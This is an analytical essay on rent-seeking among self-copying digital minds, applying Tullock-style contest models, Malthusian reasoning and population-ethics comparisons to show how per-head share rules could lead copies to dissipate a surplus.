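# Copying for a Larger Share: Rent Dissipation among Digital Minds

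## Background: copies, shares and rents

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. Copying software is quick and exact, so a digital mind with access to spare hardware could make many copies of itself. Where resources are divided among minds by head count, a mind that copies itself increases the combined share that it and its copies receive, without producing anything. Economists have studied similar contests among people, called rent-seeking, since the 1960s. Their main worry is that the contestants use up much of what they are competing for.

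Suppose four digital minds agree to divide 1,000 units of resources equally per head, so each expects 250. Before the division, one of them copies itself. The copying adds no resources, so each of the five minds now gets 200 units. The original and its copy get 400 between them, while the other three minds each get 50 less than they expected.

Each running copy of a digital mind, including the original, is an instance. A lineage is an original and all the copies descended from it. The opening case begins with four lineages of one instance each and ends with four lineages and five instances. The resources to be divided are the surplus, S. The share rule sets each party's share of the surplus based on facts about the parties, such as their number or the strength of their claims. In this case the rule counts instances. A rule that counted lineages would have left the copier with 250. Steepness,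 r, measures how strongly a lineage's share depends on its number of instances. At r = 0 the share does not depend on that number, and at r = 1 it is proportional to it, as in the opening case.

The copying cost, c, is the real resources needed to create one instance and run it at bare upkeep, mostly hardware and electricity. Suppose c is 20 units. The copying lineage gains 150 units, spends 20 and ends up 130 ahead. The other three lineages lose 150 between them, so the four together have 980 units, down from 1,000. If c were 200, the same copy would leave its lineage 50 units worse off.

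### How a transfer can cause a loss

In economics, rent is income that comes from a party's position rather than from producing anything. David Henderson's entry on rent seeking in Econlib's encyclopedia traces the word to David Ricardo, who used it for any payment beyond what is needed to keep a resource in its present use. Someone who earns $150,000 but would stay in the job for anything over $130,000 collects $20,000 in rent. The copier's extra 150 units are also rent, since they come from counting as two when the shares are divided. Rent-seeking is the effort to get such income. The economists who developed the idea were thinking mainly of government privileges, and Henderson thinks "privilege seeking" would have been a better name.

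Gordon Tullock set out the idea in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967), starting from a puzzle about how economists measured the cost of monopoly. When a monopolist raises its price, some customers stop buying, and nobody gains what they lose. Those who keep buying pay more, but the monopolist receives the extra. Economists of the time counted only the lost sales as a cost to society and treated the higher payments as a transfer. Tullock recalled in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept* (2003) that two studies using this method put the damage from American monopoly at 0.07 and 0.01 percent of national product, which was hard to reconcile with the profession's dislike of monopoly.

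Tullock answered by asking what the monopolist had paid for its position. A firm that can earn a monopoly profit of $100 by spending $99 to drive out its rivals will do so and end up $1 richer. Its customers are still $100 poorer, and the $99 was spent on efforts that produced nothing anyone wanted. Theft works the same way. The thief's gain may match the victim's loss, but thieves also put work into stealing, and householders into stopping them. In *The Cost of Transfers* (1971), Tullock extended the argument to charity, government redistribution, war and bargaining, and stressed that people spend resources to resist a transfer as well as to obtain one. The three minds that did not copy themselves in the opening case have that second motive, since each could make a copy just to get its old share back.

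The term "rent-seeking" came from Anne Krueger's *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), which drew on her work on import licences in India and Turkey. When a government limits imports, a licence is valuable because its holder can buy at the world price and sell at the higher domestic price. Some governments divided licences for consumer goods in proportion to wholesalers' applications. Almost anyone could become a wholesaler, and so many did that each firm was too small to work efficiently and earned only an ordinary return. Fewer resources could have distributed the same goods. This is the closest example in the founding papers to a division per head, with the surplus wholesaler corresponding to the extra instance of a digital mind. Where governments divided licences by factory capacity, owners with idle machinery could still gain by installing more. Krueger also came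 across Turkish exporters who shipped stones and dumped them overboard to collect export subsidies, a story retold in Econlib's *Anne O. Krueger*.

Krueger put the value of rents at 7.3 percent of India's national income in 1964, and the value of Turkey's import licences alone at about 15 percent of its national product in 1968. These figures equal the loss from rent-seeking only if people use up the full value of the rents in competing for them. In her model they do, because workers leave farming to chase licences until the average return from distributing and licence-seeking together falls to the farm wage. The wages that the licence-seekers give up then add up to the whole value of the rents. Rent dissipation, the fraction of a contested surplus that the contestants use up in competing for it, is therefore 1 in her model. Henderson points out that she did not estimate how much people actually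 spent competing for the rents, and Tullock himself later came to think, tentatively, that spending on rent-seeking in democracies is not very large.

In *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation* (1974), Richard Posner explicitly assumed full dissipation. He assumed that firms spend on winning a monopoly until the last dollar spent raises their expected gain by one dollar, and that the cost of trying does not rise as more firms try. If ten firms have equal chances of winning a monopoly worth $1 million, each will spend $100,000. The winner looks very profitable, but the ten firms together have spent the whole million. The losers bear most of the cost, which Posner thought helped explain why it had gone largely unnoticed.

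### Malthus, and what fast copying adds

The other half of the worry is much older and appears in Thomas Malthus's *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). Malthus imagined a country with just enough food to support its people comfortably. The population grows before the food supply does, so food for seven million people must feed seven and a half or eight million. There are more labourers than work available, so wages fall while food prices rise, and eventually raising a family becomes so hard that the population stops growing. Cheap labour then encourages farmers to cultivate more land until the food supply catches up, and the cycle starts again. Gains in income per head do not last, because population growth pushes income back towards subsistence.

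Economic historians now often write the first step as an equation, w = α − βp, where w is the logarithm of the real wage, p the logarithm of population and α the level of technology. *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era*, a study of Germany from 1730 to 1870, uses this form, in which β is less than 1. Doubling the population therefore cuts the wage by less than half, because the additional workers still produce something. When minds divide a fixed surplus equally, the corresponding figure is exactly 1, so doubling their number halves each share. The opening case is harsher in this respect than Malthus's island, though it becomes milder if the copies also do useful work.

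Malthus attributed population growth to a natural attachment between the sexes, not to a wish to claim more of the nation's food. He thought that the fear of sinking in rank or of seeing one's children in rags held many people back. Under a per-head rule, a lineage has a rent-seeking motive to grow, because each new member brings in a share, most of which would otherwise have gone to other lineages. As in Malthus's account, growth of this kind could push income per head down toward subsistence.

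Human populations grow slowly because reproduction is slow and expensive. Digital minds could remove that obstacle. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2020) note that software can be copied exactly and quickly wherever there is hardware to run it, and that builders can keep adding hardware as long as its output covers the cost of making it. Malthus estimated that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, so twenty doublings, or roughly a millionfold increase, would take 500 years. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could go through centuries' worth of such growth in a fraction of a human lifetime, and each new copy would start out as a complete mind rather than an infant. If copying continued until wages only just covered the cost of another mind, pay could fall towards the cost of keeping a machine running. Such growth would also make claims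 to transfer payments what they call "effectively insatiable", and could exhaust a universal basic income. All of this is projection, though it would require little more than cheap hardware and a reason to copy.

### Transfer, waste and welfare per instance

When a lineage copies itself to get a larger share, it transfers resources from other lineages to itself. Making and running the copy also uses up resources, which are wasted if the copy adds nothing to the surplus. Each instance then has less to live on, so welfare per instance falls if having more resources makes a mind better off. These three effects are easy to confuse because they occur together in the opening case, but small changes to the case separate them. In the table, copying again uses 20 units, and the last column gives shares before those units are deducted.

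| What happens | Units moved between lineages | Units spent on copying | Average units per instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody copies | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| One lineage makes one copy | 150 | 20 | 200 |
| All four lineages make one copy each | 0 | 80 | 125 |
| A costless vote moves 150 units to one lineage and nobody copies | 150 | 0 | 250 |

If all four lineages make a copy, each ends up with its original 250 units minus the 20 it spent. Nothing has been transferred between them, and 80 units have been used up. The vote, by contrast, transfers units without using any up, though it may be grossly unfair to the three losers.

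Posner relied on the same difference when he discussed American television licences. Applicants spent heavily on hearings, trying to convince the regulator that they would serve the public best. An auction would also have cost the winner money, but the government would have received that money for the public, whereas the effort spent on hearings was lost.

Saying that copying wastes the surplus means that fewer units remain for the parties to divide or use beyond bare upkeep. This leaves open whether the additional lives are worth having. Posner conceded that some of the spending he counted was not pure waste. Airlines that could not compete on price competed on service, and passengers benefited from the better service, though by less than it cost. The resources used for copying also produce something, an instance with a life of its own. Eight minds with 125 units each may have more total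 welfare than four minds with 250 each, if the first 125 units do more for a mind than the next 125. They may have less if 125 units is barely enough to live on.

### Assumptions and main views

No group of digital minds has yet divided a surplus in this way, so the argument depends on assumptions. One is that digital minds can have welfare. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably built AI could be conscious, and they note that on some accounts a being can matter morally without consciousness. Another is that digital minds can hold claims, meaning that some institution or agreement treats an instance as having a right to a share.

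The argument also assumes that digital minds respond to incentives, but the mind in the opening case may have had no incentive to copy itself. It had 250 units before copying and now has 200. Its lineage gained, but the original instance did not, unless it cares about what its copy receives. It would care if the two share a project that either can spend units on, but it might not if each wants the units for itself. An exact copy starts with the same character and aims, so a common project is likely but not guaranteed. The rest of the discussion of lineages competing for shares assumes that their members cooperate at least in part.

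What the rule counts also matters. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice, and a rule that gave shares to persons would have to decide which. Computer scientists use the term Sybil for a false identity that one actor creates to be counted more than once. Unlike a copy, a Sybil need not have a mind behind it. For a lineage that only wants a larger share, a Sybil serves the same purpose as a copy and may well take fewer resources to create.

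The most pessimistic view is that lineages under a per-head rule will keep copying until the next copy costs as much as it brings in, by which point they will have spent most of the surplus on copies. Another view is that a great many minds with little each may have more total welfare than a few rich ones, so the copying need not be a loss. A different response is to change the share rule. One option is a splitting-proof rule, under which no party gains by dividing itself into several. Another is a bargain that starts from each party's disagreement point, which is what it would get if no agreement were reached. Others would let shares rise with numbers but make copying more expensive or limit it, for instance by requiring a bond that covers a new mind's needs or setting a quota of permits. However, any limit on entry favours those already inside, as Krueger warned about import licences.

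## The case that competitive copying wastes the surplus

The pessimistic view rests on a calculation about lineages that each choose how many instances to run, knowing that the others are choosing too. Let m lineages divide a surplus S equally per head. Lineage i runs n_i instances, and all the lineages together run N. Lineage i receives the fraction n_i/N of the surplus and pays c for every instance, which leaves it with

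S × n_i/N − c × n_i

Gordon Tullock proposed this model in 1980 for people who spend money to win a political favour. In many uses of it, n_i/N is the chance of winning the whole prize. It can also be each contestant's share of a divided prize. *Rent seeking incentives in share contests* (2018) develops this interpretation, which fits a division per head. The cost term covers the original as well as its copies. This adds c to each lineage's total cost however many copies it makes, so it doesn't affect the decision to copy.

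### How many copies each lineage makes

Suppose the four lineages of the opening case have 1,000 units to divide and each instance costs 1 unit. The first copy brings its lineage 150 units. If every lineage already has 10 instances, one more brings about 18. At 100 instances each, one more brings 1.87, which is still more than it costs. Copying stops when each lineage has 187 or 188 instances, because the gain from another copy has dropped to 1 unit.

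The general rule follows from two effects of adding an instance. The new instance collects a share of about S/N. Every instance already running loses about S/N², because the same surplus now has to stretch over one more head, and n_i of those instances belong to the lineage that made the copy. Its net gain is therefore about S/N − S × n_i/N², or S(N − n_i)/N². A lineage keeps copying until this equals c. Since the lineages are identical, each has N/m instances at that point, and a little algebra gives

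N = S(m − 1)/(mc)

The total spent on instances is Nc = S(m − 1)/m, so copying uses up a fraction (m − 1)/m of the surplus. The income per instance is S/N = cm/(m − 1).

With S = 1,000, m = 4 and c = 1, the lineages run 750 instances in total and spend 750 units, or 75 percent of the surplus, on their upkeep. Each instance receives 1.33 units and uses 1 for upkeep. Each lineage has 62.5 units left over, compared with 249 if nobody had copied.

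This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. In *The theory of contests*, a survey of such models, Corchón proves that a contest between identical parties with these costs has only one equilibrium, in which they all spend the same. He also notes that banning the contest would leave every party better off, because each spends only to keep the share it would have had anyway. But if one lineage held back alone, staying at a single instance while the other three ran 187 or 188 each, it would receive less than 2 units.

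### Cheaper copies and more lineages

If the copying cost falls to 0.01, the four lineages run 75,000 instances, still spend 75 percent of the surplus, and each instance receives 0.0133 units. The wasted fraction does not depend on the copying cost, because lineages make a hundred times as many copies when each copy costs a hundredth as much. Each lineage still has 62.5 units left, but must spread them over a hundred times as many members.

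| Lineages | Copying cost | Instances in all | Fraction of surplus spent | Units per instance | Units left per lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 500 | 50% | 2.00 | 250 |
| 4 | 1 | 750 | 75% | 1.33 | 62.5 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 75,000 | 75% | 0.0133 | 62.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 900 | 90% | 1.11 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 | 990 | 99% | 1.01 | 0.1 |

The wasted fraction rises with the number of lineages. When a lineage makes a copy, it bears the dilution of its own members' shares and ignores the dilution of everyone else's. With two lineages, half the dilution falls on the copier, but with a hundred, only a hundredth does, so dilution hardly deters it from copying.

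The result holds only if making a copy takes few resources relative to a share. In the opening case, the first copy brings 150 units, so nobody copies if making one takes more than that. The formula then no longer applies, and the higher resource requirement does prevent the waste.

Lineages can also lower c themselves. In the paper on digital minds discussed earlier, Shulman and Bostrom cite the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that, up to speeds well beyond a human's, running a mind twice as fast takes close to twice the hardware. If so, the hardware that runs one mind at full speed could run two at half speed. Under a per-head rule, a lineage gains by making this switch, and it keeps gaining by running smaller and slower minds, down to the least that counts as a mind under the rule. If every lineage does this, none gets more units than before.

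### Steeper and flatter share rules

A division per head has a steepness of 1. Tullock's model covers other rules by raising the number of instances to the power r, so that lineage i receives n_i^r divided by the sum of the same term over all lineages. At r = 0.5, a lineage needs four times as many instances to double its weight. The same calculation as before, which Corchón sets out for a general exponent, gives

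fraction wasted = r(m − 1)/m

Four lineages under a rule where r = 0.5 waste 37.5 percent of the surplus instead of 75 percent. At r = 0, no lineage has a reason to copy.

For r above 1, the formula holds only up to r = m/(m − 1), which is 2 for two lineages and 4/3 for four. The waste is exactly 1 at that limit. Beyond it, the formula gives a waste greater than the whole surplus, which cannot be an equilibrium because any lineage would do better by not competing. Tullock nevertheless discussed such cases at length. In *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994) found that two contestants would instead choose their spending at random, according to fixed probabilities. On average, their combined spending would be close to the prize but never above it. If bids come in whole units and the prize is worth Q units, the average waste in a symmetric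 equilibrium is at least 1 − 2/Q, or 99.8 percent for a surplus worth 1,000 copies.

The steepest possible rule gives everything to the lineage with the most instances, and voting could work this way. Shulman and Bostrom point out that, under democratic principles, a large enough majority of digital minds would control transfer payments and the whole system of property. They expect that people who could duplicate themselves would change their constitutions to stop whoever could afford the most "voting-clones" from winning elections.

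Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, analysed contests in which the highest spender takes an indivisible prize. No fixed pair of outlays can be an equilibrium. If one lineage has 400 instances, a rival with 401 takes the whole surplus, and if the rival gives up, 400 is far more than the winner needs. So the contestants again choose at random. With two contestants, every amount from zero up to the full value of the prize is equally likely, and each spends half the prize on average. With three, each spends a third on average. The expected total is always the full value of the prize, even with only two contestants, whereas earlier writers had needed many competitors to reach that result. Hillman and Samet also found that the waste falls if taking part requires some minimum outlay, or if the contestants dislike risk.

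### What happens when new lineages can enter

The analysis so far assumes a fixed number of lineages. Each of the four lineages in the example finishes with 62.5 units, which would attract anyone able to start a fifth. Posner's assumption of full waste, described earlier, depends on such entry. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* gives the reasoning that contestants who together spend less than the prize make a profit, which draws in others until no profit is left.

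After paying for its instances, each of the m lineages has S/m² left. Suppose that starting a new lineage costs F, perhaps for designing a mind that counts as distinct. New lineages enter until S/m² = F. If S is 1,000 units and F is 10, ten lineages enter. Together they spend 900 units on instances and 100 on entry, which is the whole surplus. The total is S for any F, because the lineages spend S − S/m on instances and m × F, which equals S/m, on entry. Corchón gets the same number of entrants by supposing, as Krueger did with her farm workers, that each entrant gives up a productive job worth F.

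Free entry weakens the case for taxing or obstructing copies. Even with four lineages, a higher cost per copy doesn't change the fraction of the surplus wasted, and with free entry that fraction is 1 whatever a copy costs. A higher entry cost F reduces the number of lineages, but each one that enters pays more. If the government collected F as a fee, however, those payments would be a transfer to the public rather than a loss.

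### A party that cannot copy

Suppose a human with a single claim divides a surplus S of 1,000 units with a lineage that can copy itself at a cost c of 1 unit per copy. The lineage stops copying when the number of claimants, N, reaches √(S/c), or about 32 including the human. The human's share falls from 500 units to about 32. Making the copies uses only about 3 percent of the surplus, and the lineage keeps the rest.

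If a second lineage also copies itself, each lineage runs about 250 instances. The human then keeps about 2 units, and copying uses up half the surplus.

| Parties | Cost | Human receives | Spent on copies | Left for copying lineages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and one lineage | 1 | 32 | 3% | 938 |
| Human and one lineage | 0.01 | 3 | 0.3% | 994 |
| Human and two lineages | 1 | 2 | 50% | 498 |
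| Human and two lineages | 0.01 | 0.02 | 50% | 500 |

A lone copier stops early because, once it holds nearly all the surplus, another copy would mostly take units from its own members. Its copying almost entirely transfers surplus rather than wasting it, and when copying takes fewer resources, the transfer grows and the waste shrinks. Two rival lineages keep copying because each can still take units from the other. They waste about as much as they would if the human had no claim, because the human's claim is small.

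Whether the human receives 32 units or 2 may matter less to them than losing most of the original 500 in either case. A low rate of waste is therefore poor evidence that a share rule treats slow-breeding parties well.

Lineages that can copy only at a higher cost fall between these cases. Corchón shows that a contestant spends nothing if its costs are too far above its rivals'. Three lineages that pay 1 unit per instance will copy until each instance receives 1.5 units. A fourth lineage that has to pay 1.5 units or more per copy gains nothing by copying, so it receives only its original's share. Unequal costs also reduce waste when both sides copy. If one lineage pays 1 unit per instance and its only rival pays 3, they divide the surplus three to one and spend 37.5 percent of it, compared with 50 percent if their costs were equal.

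### The basic-income argument

Shulman and Bostrom use similar reasoning to warn about a universal basic income. If AI put many people out of work, governments might use taxes to fund this regular payment to everyone. But if digital minds that can copy themselves quickly had at least as strong a claim to it as humans do, an equal payment would have to fall below what a human needs to live, towards what a digital mind needs.

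In a small example, a government divides 1,000 units equally among 100 people, who get 10 each. Two lineages then gain the right to the payment and can copy themselves at a cost of 1 unit per copy. They stop when there are about 585 claimants and each payment is about 1.7 units. If a copy costs 0.01 units instead, there are about 50,000 claimants and each payment is about 0.02 units, so the 100 people who once shared the whole budget receive about 2 units between them.

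In this example the budget is fixed, so the claims eventually stop growing. A government would face a worse problem if it promised 10 units per head and let the budget grow to meet the promise. The phrase "effectively insatiable" is closest to literally true in that case, because every copy would bring in 10 units at a cost of 1, however many already existed, and no lineage would have a reason to stop before the treasury was empty.

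Paying by need would not help the humans. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a payment aimed at equal benefit instead of equal amounts would go to the digital minds with the lowest living costs. The money that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year. They think a government could avoid the problem only by favouring humans over minds with equal or greater claims, by restricting how fast digital minds reproduce, or by doing some of both. Both policies go against principles that many people now accept.

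The argument holds only if each new mind brings in less tax than it draws from the budget. If digital minds earn little more than their upkeep, they will have little to tax, and the revenue will have to come from the owners of the hardware, the energy and the land. The budget would come under the same pressure even if people or firms created digital minds for companionship or research rather than for the payment.

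### Why a few eager copiers may be enough

The equilibrium assumes that every lineage wants a larger share and works out how to get it. Many digital minds might not care, or might think that copying for gain is wrong. Bostrom answers that differences in reproduction compound, an argument he applies to AI in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014). If some lineages copy more than others and pass on the tendency, most minds will eventually belong to lineages that copy a lot.

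Bostrom (2009) had already made the argument about people, in an essay on the future of humanity. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that regards high fertility as a blessing, averaged nine children per woman. Their numbers grew even though many members left. Human societies change too quickly for anyone to know where such trends lead, but if present conditions stayed the same, he wrote, "Malthus would eventually be vindicated".

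For digital minds the process could be much faster, and a copy would have exactly the same attitude to copying as its original. Suppose 1,000 lineages start with one instance each, and 999 never copy while one doubles every month. After ten months, that lineage's 1,024 instances outnumber all the others combined. After twenty months, if there is hardware to run them, it has more than a million instances and makes up 99.9 percent of the population.

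Selection can also push copying past the point where calculating lineages would stop. Suppose that one of the four lineages in the example with c = 1 makes a copy whenever the copy's own share will cover its upkeep, ignoring how much the copy reduces its other members' shares. It will stop only when there are 1,000 instances in total, each receiving exactly 1 unit. The three calculating lineages no longer gain from their extra instances, so they do best to shrink back to one instance each. The eager lineage ends up with the other 997. Upkeep has then used up the whole surplus, and the other three have gained nothing by holding back.

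This makes individual restraint a weak safeguard, but only if lineages differ in how much they copy, the difference lasts, and nothing interrupts the growth of those that copy most. None of these conditions is guaranteed. An authority that limited copying could interrupt the growth. So could a rule that gave each lineage a fixed share, because a lineage that copied more would then divide its own share among more members without taking anything from the others.

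### Copying for wages

Robin Hanson has argued since the 1990s that cheap copying would drive pay down to subsistence. He writes about emulations, or ems, which are digital minds made by scanning a human brain and running the result as software. In the blog post *Ems Like Alters?* he repeats a 2008 forecast that employers would run millions of copies of each expensively trained em, pay them little more than their running costs, and evict them from their bodies when their training goes out of date.

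As in a contest for shares, the result is a great many minds, each with barely enough to run on. But an employer pays for another em only if its work is worth at least its wage. Under a per-head rule, a lineage pays for another copy because the copy brings in a share, whether or not it does any work.

Suppose that N instances together produce 100 × √N units, so each additional instance adds less than the last, and that each needs 1 unit of upkeep. In a competitive labour market, instances multiply until the last one adds exactly 1 unit to output. This happens at 2,500 instances, which also leaves the most output after upkeep. Now suppose that four lineages split this output equally among all their instances. Each new instance collects an average share, which is larger than what it adds, so the lineages keep copying until there are about 7,650 instances in total.

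| How instances receive their income | Instances | Output | Upkeep | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages in a competitive market | 2,500 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Four lineages share output per head | 7,656 | 8,750 | 7,656 | 1,094 |
| Eager copiers share output per head | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |

The ems who work for wages are no better off than the eager copiers, since each receives exactly its upkeep. The 2,500 units left over go to whoever owns the scarce hardware, land or energy. Low pay in Hanson's market is therefore a problem of distribution, which could be corrected by taxing the owners or giving ems a stake. If a government paid out the tax proceeds per head, however, it would bring back the motive to copy for a share. A commenter on *Ems Like Alters?* argued that the outcome depends heavily on property rights. If ems owned the blueprints from which employers copied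 them, they would collect some of the rent.

Selection favours different traits in the two settings. Hanson expects ems to adopt whatever attitudes make their clan, a group of close copies, most productive. If being casual about ending copies' lives makes a clan more productive, he expects that attitude to spread. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group guide to the second part of Bostrom's chapter, includes the related suggestion that employers' choices might select AI minds for liking a life close to slavery. A contest for shares would instead favour minds that need few resources to run and are willing to copy themselves, whether or not they are productive.

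Shulman and Bostrom, citing Hanson, predict that copying for wages would drive wages down. Humans and older, less efficient digital minds might then be unable to live on their pay. That would create the need for a basic income, which would in turn create a reason to copy for a share of it, even without any change in technology.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The copies in the basic model produce nothing, but giving them useful work need not reduce the waste. Corchón allows for a prize that grows with the contestants' effort. If each instance adds a units to the surplus, and a is less than c, the lineages behave as though an instance cost only c − a, so they make more of them. With four lineages, a starting surplus of 1,000, c = 1 and a = 0.5, they run 1,500 instances, which cost 1,500 units and produce 750. That leaves 250 units, the same as when the copies produce nothing. Work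 reduces the waste in this model only if each copy produces at least as much as it costs, in which case copying is worthwhile even without a share rule.

The assumption of a constant cost matters more. If each additional copy costs its lineage more than the one before, copying slows down. When a lineage's total cost rises with the square of its numbers, the four lineages waste 37.5 percent of the surplus instead of 75. But Cornes and Hartley (2001), in *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies*, found that rising costs usually fail to prevent full waste when there are many contestants, because each one spends so little that its costs have barely begun to rise. The exception is a contest in which the first bit of effort has an unlimited effect relative to its cost. A cost that rises with the square of numbers fits this exception, because the first fraction of a copy costs almost nothing.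 A real copy needs a whole machine, so the exception probably does not apply.

Costs might also rise because lineages bid against one another for a limited stock of hardware. Suppose there are only 100 machines and running each one uses 1 unit of real resources. The four lineages will bid the price up to 7.5 units per machine and pay 750 in total, just as before. But only 100 of those units cover real resources, and the other 650 go to the machines' owners. The lineages are no better off, but the true loss is only 100 units plus the value of whatever else the machines could have been doing. So when hardware is scarce, spending on copying can greatly overstate the waste.

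The model also assumes that all lineages choose at the same time. If one of four lineages commits first and the others respond, it runs about 417 instances to discourage them, they run about 139 each, and the waste rises to 83 percent. With two identical lineages, the order makes no difference. With two lineages whose costs are 1 and 3, letting the high-cost one go first lowers the waste from 37.5 to about 22 percent, because it runs few instances and its rival no longer has to guard against more. Tullock also discussed contests with alternating bids, and Baye and colleagues list later work that formalised them. If copying were visible and rivals could match it within seconds, a lineage would know that making a copy would gain it nothing, which might discourage copying altogether. None of these versions shows how real contestants behave, which is a question for experiments.

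The model treats each lineage as one party, but members who care about a common project might still leave the expense of copying to one another, as members of large groups often do with shared costs. Corchón finds that in contests between groups, the number of members does not affect a group's total spending if costs are constant and every member values the group's success in full. Exact copies with a shared aim would come closer to meeting the second condition than most human groups do.

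A lineage's gain in the model is units received minus units spent, so doubling the surplus doubles the number of copies. Contestants with other preferences can respond differently. *Rent seeking incentives in share contests* presents a theory in which a larger prize may lead to more effort or to less. Lineages that cared little about units beyond a comfortable level might stop copying well before the formula implies. The formula also assigns no value to the lives that the upkeep sustains.

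Finally, the model takes the share rule as given. A government that pays a stipend per head has chosen r = 1, and the waste follows from that choice. But when parties bargain over a surplus, they haven't chosen such a rule, and it is far from obvious that adding members would raise a lineage's share in proportion, or at all.

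## The case that many poor copies need not be a loss

The pessimistic calculation counts every unit of upkeep as lost. That is reasonable for most of the contests Tullock, Krueger and Posner had in mind, because spending on lobbying or licence hearings produces little of value. But in a copying contest, the spending keeps minds running. In the example with S = 1,000 and c = 1, the four lineages spend 750 units on the upkeep of 750 instances. If those instances have lives worth living, that upkeep has produced something of value, and perhaps more welfare than the four original minds would have got from the same 750 units.

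### Hanson's defence of poor lives

Robin Hanson, who forecast subsistence wages for ems, does not think a crowded world of poor ems would be bad. His reasons go back to *If Uploads Come First* (1994), an essay that imagines a contract lawyer who has become an upload, his word at the time for an em. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She is indifferent to having more minds like hers around, and the copy would start without her job, her spouse or her possessions. Hanson thought she might agree if the copy would find its life worth living, which for her might depend on whether its wages, plus any starting wealth, covered some minimum standard of living. Uploads who reason like this keep copying until wages fall to their minimum. The copies are then poor, but each has a life that its original judged better than none.

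Hanson inferred that uploads would not consider falling wealth per copy a bad thing. Their choices would show that they preferred many poorer copies to one richer one, just as parents prefer children to the money and leisure they could have had instead. The comparison works for a lineage that divides its own resources. Under a per-head rule, a lineage also copies to defend its share, and all four lineages would have more left over if none had copied. Their copying shows only that each would rather copy than hold back while the others copy.

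Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes ems who live mostly in virtual reality and work most of the time for wages near subsistence. He reminded readers that such wages were normal for nearly all animals and for nearly all humans until a few centuries ago, and still are for a billion people. The economist Bryan Caplan quoted this passage in a critical review for Econlib (2016) and thought that Hanson's efforts to calm readers kept backfiring. The comparison is weak evidence that such lives are good. Survey data in Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) show that people living in poverty do not share the romantic view some outsiders take of it, though people can dislike being poor and still be glad to be alive.

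A better argument is that em poverty would lack much of what makes human poverty hard. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 18*, Hanson wrote that ems might have to work long hours to survive, but would have no pain, hunger, cold or sickness unless they wanted them, and that their surroundings would look luxurious to us. One commenter replied that ems who cared about such comforts would lose out to ems who didn't and who focused entirely on work. Hanson agreed that the surroundings must not distract too much, but thought this left plenty of room for luxury.

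The 1994 essay also describes a floor under living standards. Wages cannot fall further once a cut in living standards would make uploads so much less productive that they could not afford even the lower standard. A contest for shares has no such floor, because an instance collects the same share whether it works well or can barely function.

Hanson expected copying to select for minds that value life even when it is hard, since the few uploads willing to work for the lowest wages would soon have the most copies. This weakens the argument from choice, because a mind can want to go on living or be copied without enjoying its life. Once selection favours minds that agree to be copied on almost any terms, their agreement is poor evidence that their lives are good. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) raises a related worry, exploring dystopian futures in which evolution continues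 to produce complex and intelligent organisation. In *Superintelligence* he added that competition might eventually produce minds with no conscious experience, if consciousness did not help them earn a wage.

In another post for Econlib (2016), Caplan argued that Hanson's neglect of biological humans made sense only if ems were literally conscious. But he wrote in a further Econlib post (2016) that the scenario, put in plain English, is "very bright", with immense prosperity for biological humans.

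Hanson points out that foragers criticised farmers and farmers criticised industrial society, so he thinks people should look closely at what ems enjoy and take pride in before disowning them as descendants. If people still reject a future of ems after that, he says he cannot confidently call them wrong.

### Total welfare in the contest

Suppose that each instance uses 1 unit of its share for upkeep and consumes the rest, so that its consumption is

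y = S/N − 1

Suppose also that its welfare is the square root of y. Each extra unit then adds less welfare than the one before, and an instance with nothing beyond upkeep has a life that is neither good nor bad. With S = 1,000, the total welfare of N instances is N√y = √(N(1,000 − N)).

Bare upkeep may be too low a threshold for a life worth living. If welfare is √y − 1 instead, a life is worth living only when an instance has more than 1 unit beyond upkeep.

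| Instances | Units beyond upkeep, per instance | Total welfare if each has √y | Total welfare if each has √y − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (nobody copies) | 249 | 63 | 59 |
| 146 | 5.8 | 353 | 207 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0 |
| 750 (the contest's equilibrium) | 0.33 | 433 | −317 |
| 1,000 (eager copiers) | 0 | 0 | −1,000 |

With the lower bar, the best number of instances is 500. The lineages overshoot it and reach 750, but total welfare is still almost seven times what it would be if nobody had copied. With the higher bar, the best number is about 146, and every instance at the equilibrium has a bad life. The equilibrium has the same total welfare as the four rich instances there would be without copying if a life becomes worth living at about a quarter of a unit beyond upkeep. All 750 lives would then be slightly good, since each instance has a third of a unit beyond upkeep.

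With the lower bar, copying leads to less total welfare than not copying once there are about 32 lineages or more, because so little is left after upkeep. For example, a hundred lineages that never copied would have a total welfare of 300. In equilibrium they run 990 instances, and the total falls to about 99.

These totals assume that lineages care only about units left over. Suppose each lineage instead tries to maximise its own members' total welfare. With the higher bar, the four lineages stop at about 388 instances, and total welfare is about 99, compared with 59 if nobody copies. In this example, then, competition fills the world with bad lives only if lineages are willing to create them, and Hanson's lawyer would not be. With the lower bar, however, the same goal leads to more copying, 875 instances in all, and total welfare drops from 433 to 331.

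When copies need less upkeep, the possible gain and the possible loss in total welfare both grow. If each instance needs 0.01 units of upkeep and the lineages go back to maximising leftover units, they run 75,000 instances. Total welfare is then about 4,330 with the lower bar and about −70,700 with the higher one, if the higher bar stays at 1 unit.

### What different views in population ethics imply

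Adding up welfare is only one way to compare populations of different sizes, a problem philosophers call population ethics. The next table compares the contest's equilibrium with the outcome if nobody copies, using the lower bar throughout.

| What counts | Nobody copies | Equilibrium of 750 |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 63 | 433 |
| Average welfare | 15.8 | 0.58 |
| Total after subtracting 1 per life (a critical level) | 59 | −317 |
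| Welfare of the four originals only | 63 | 2.3 |

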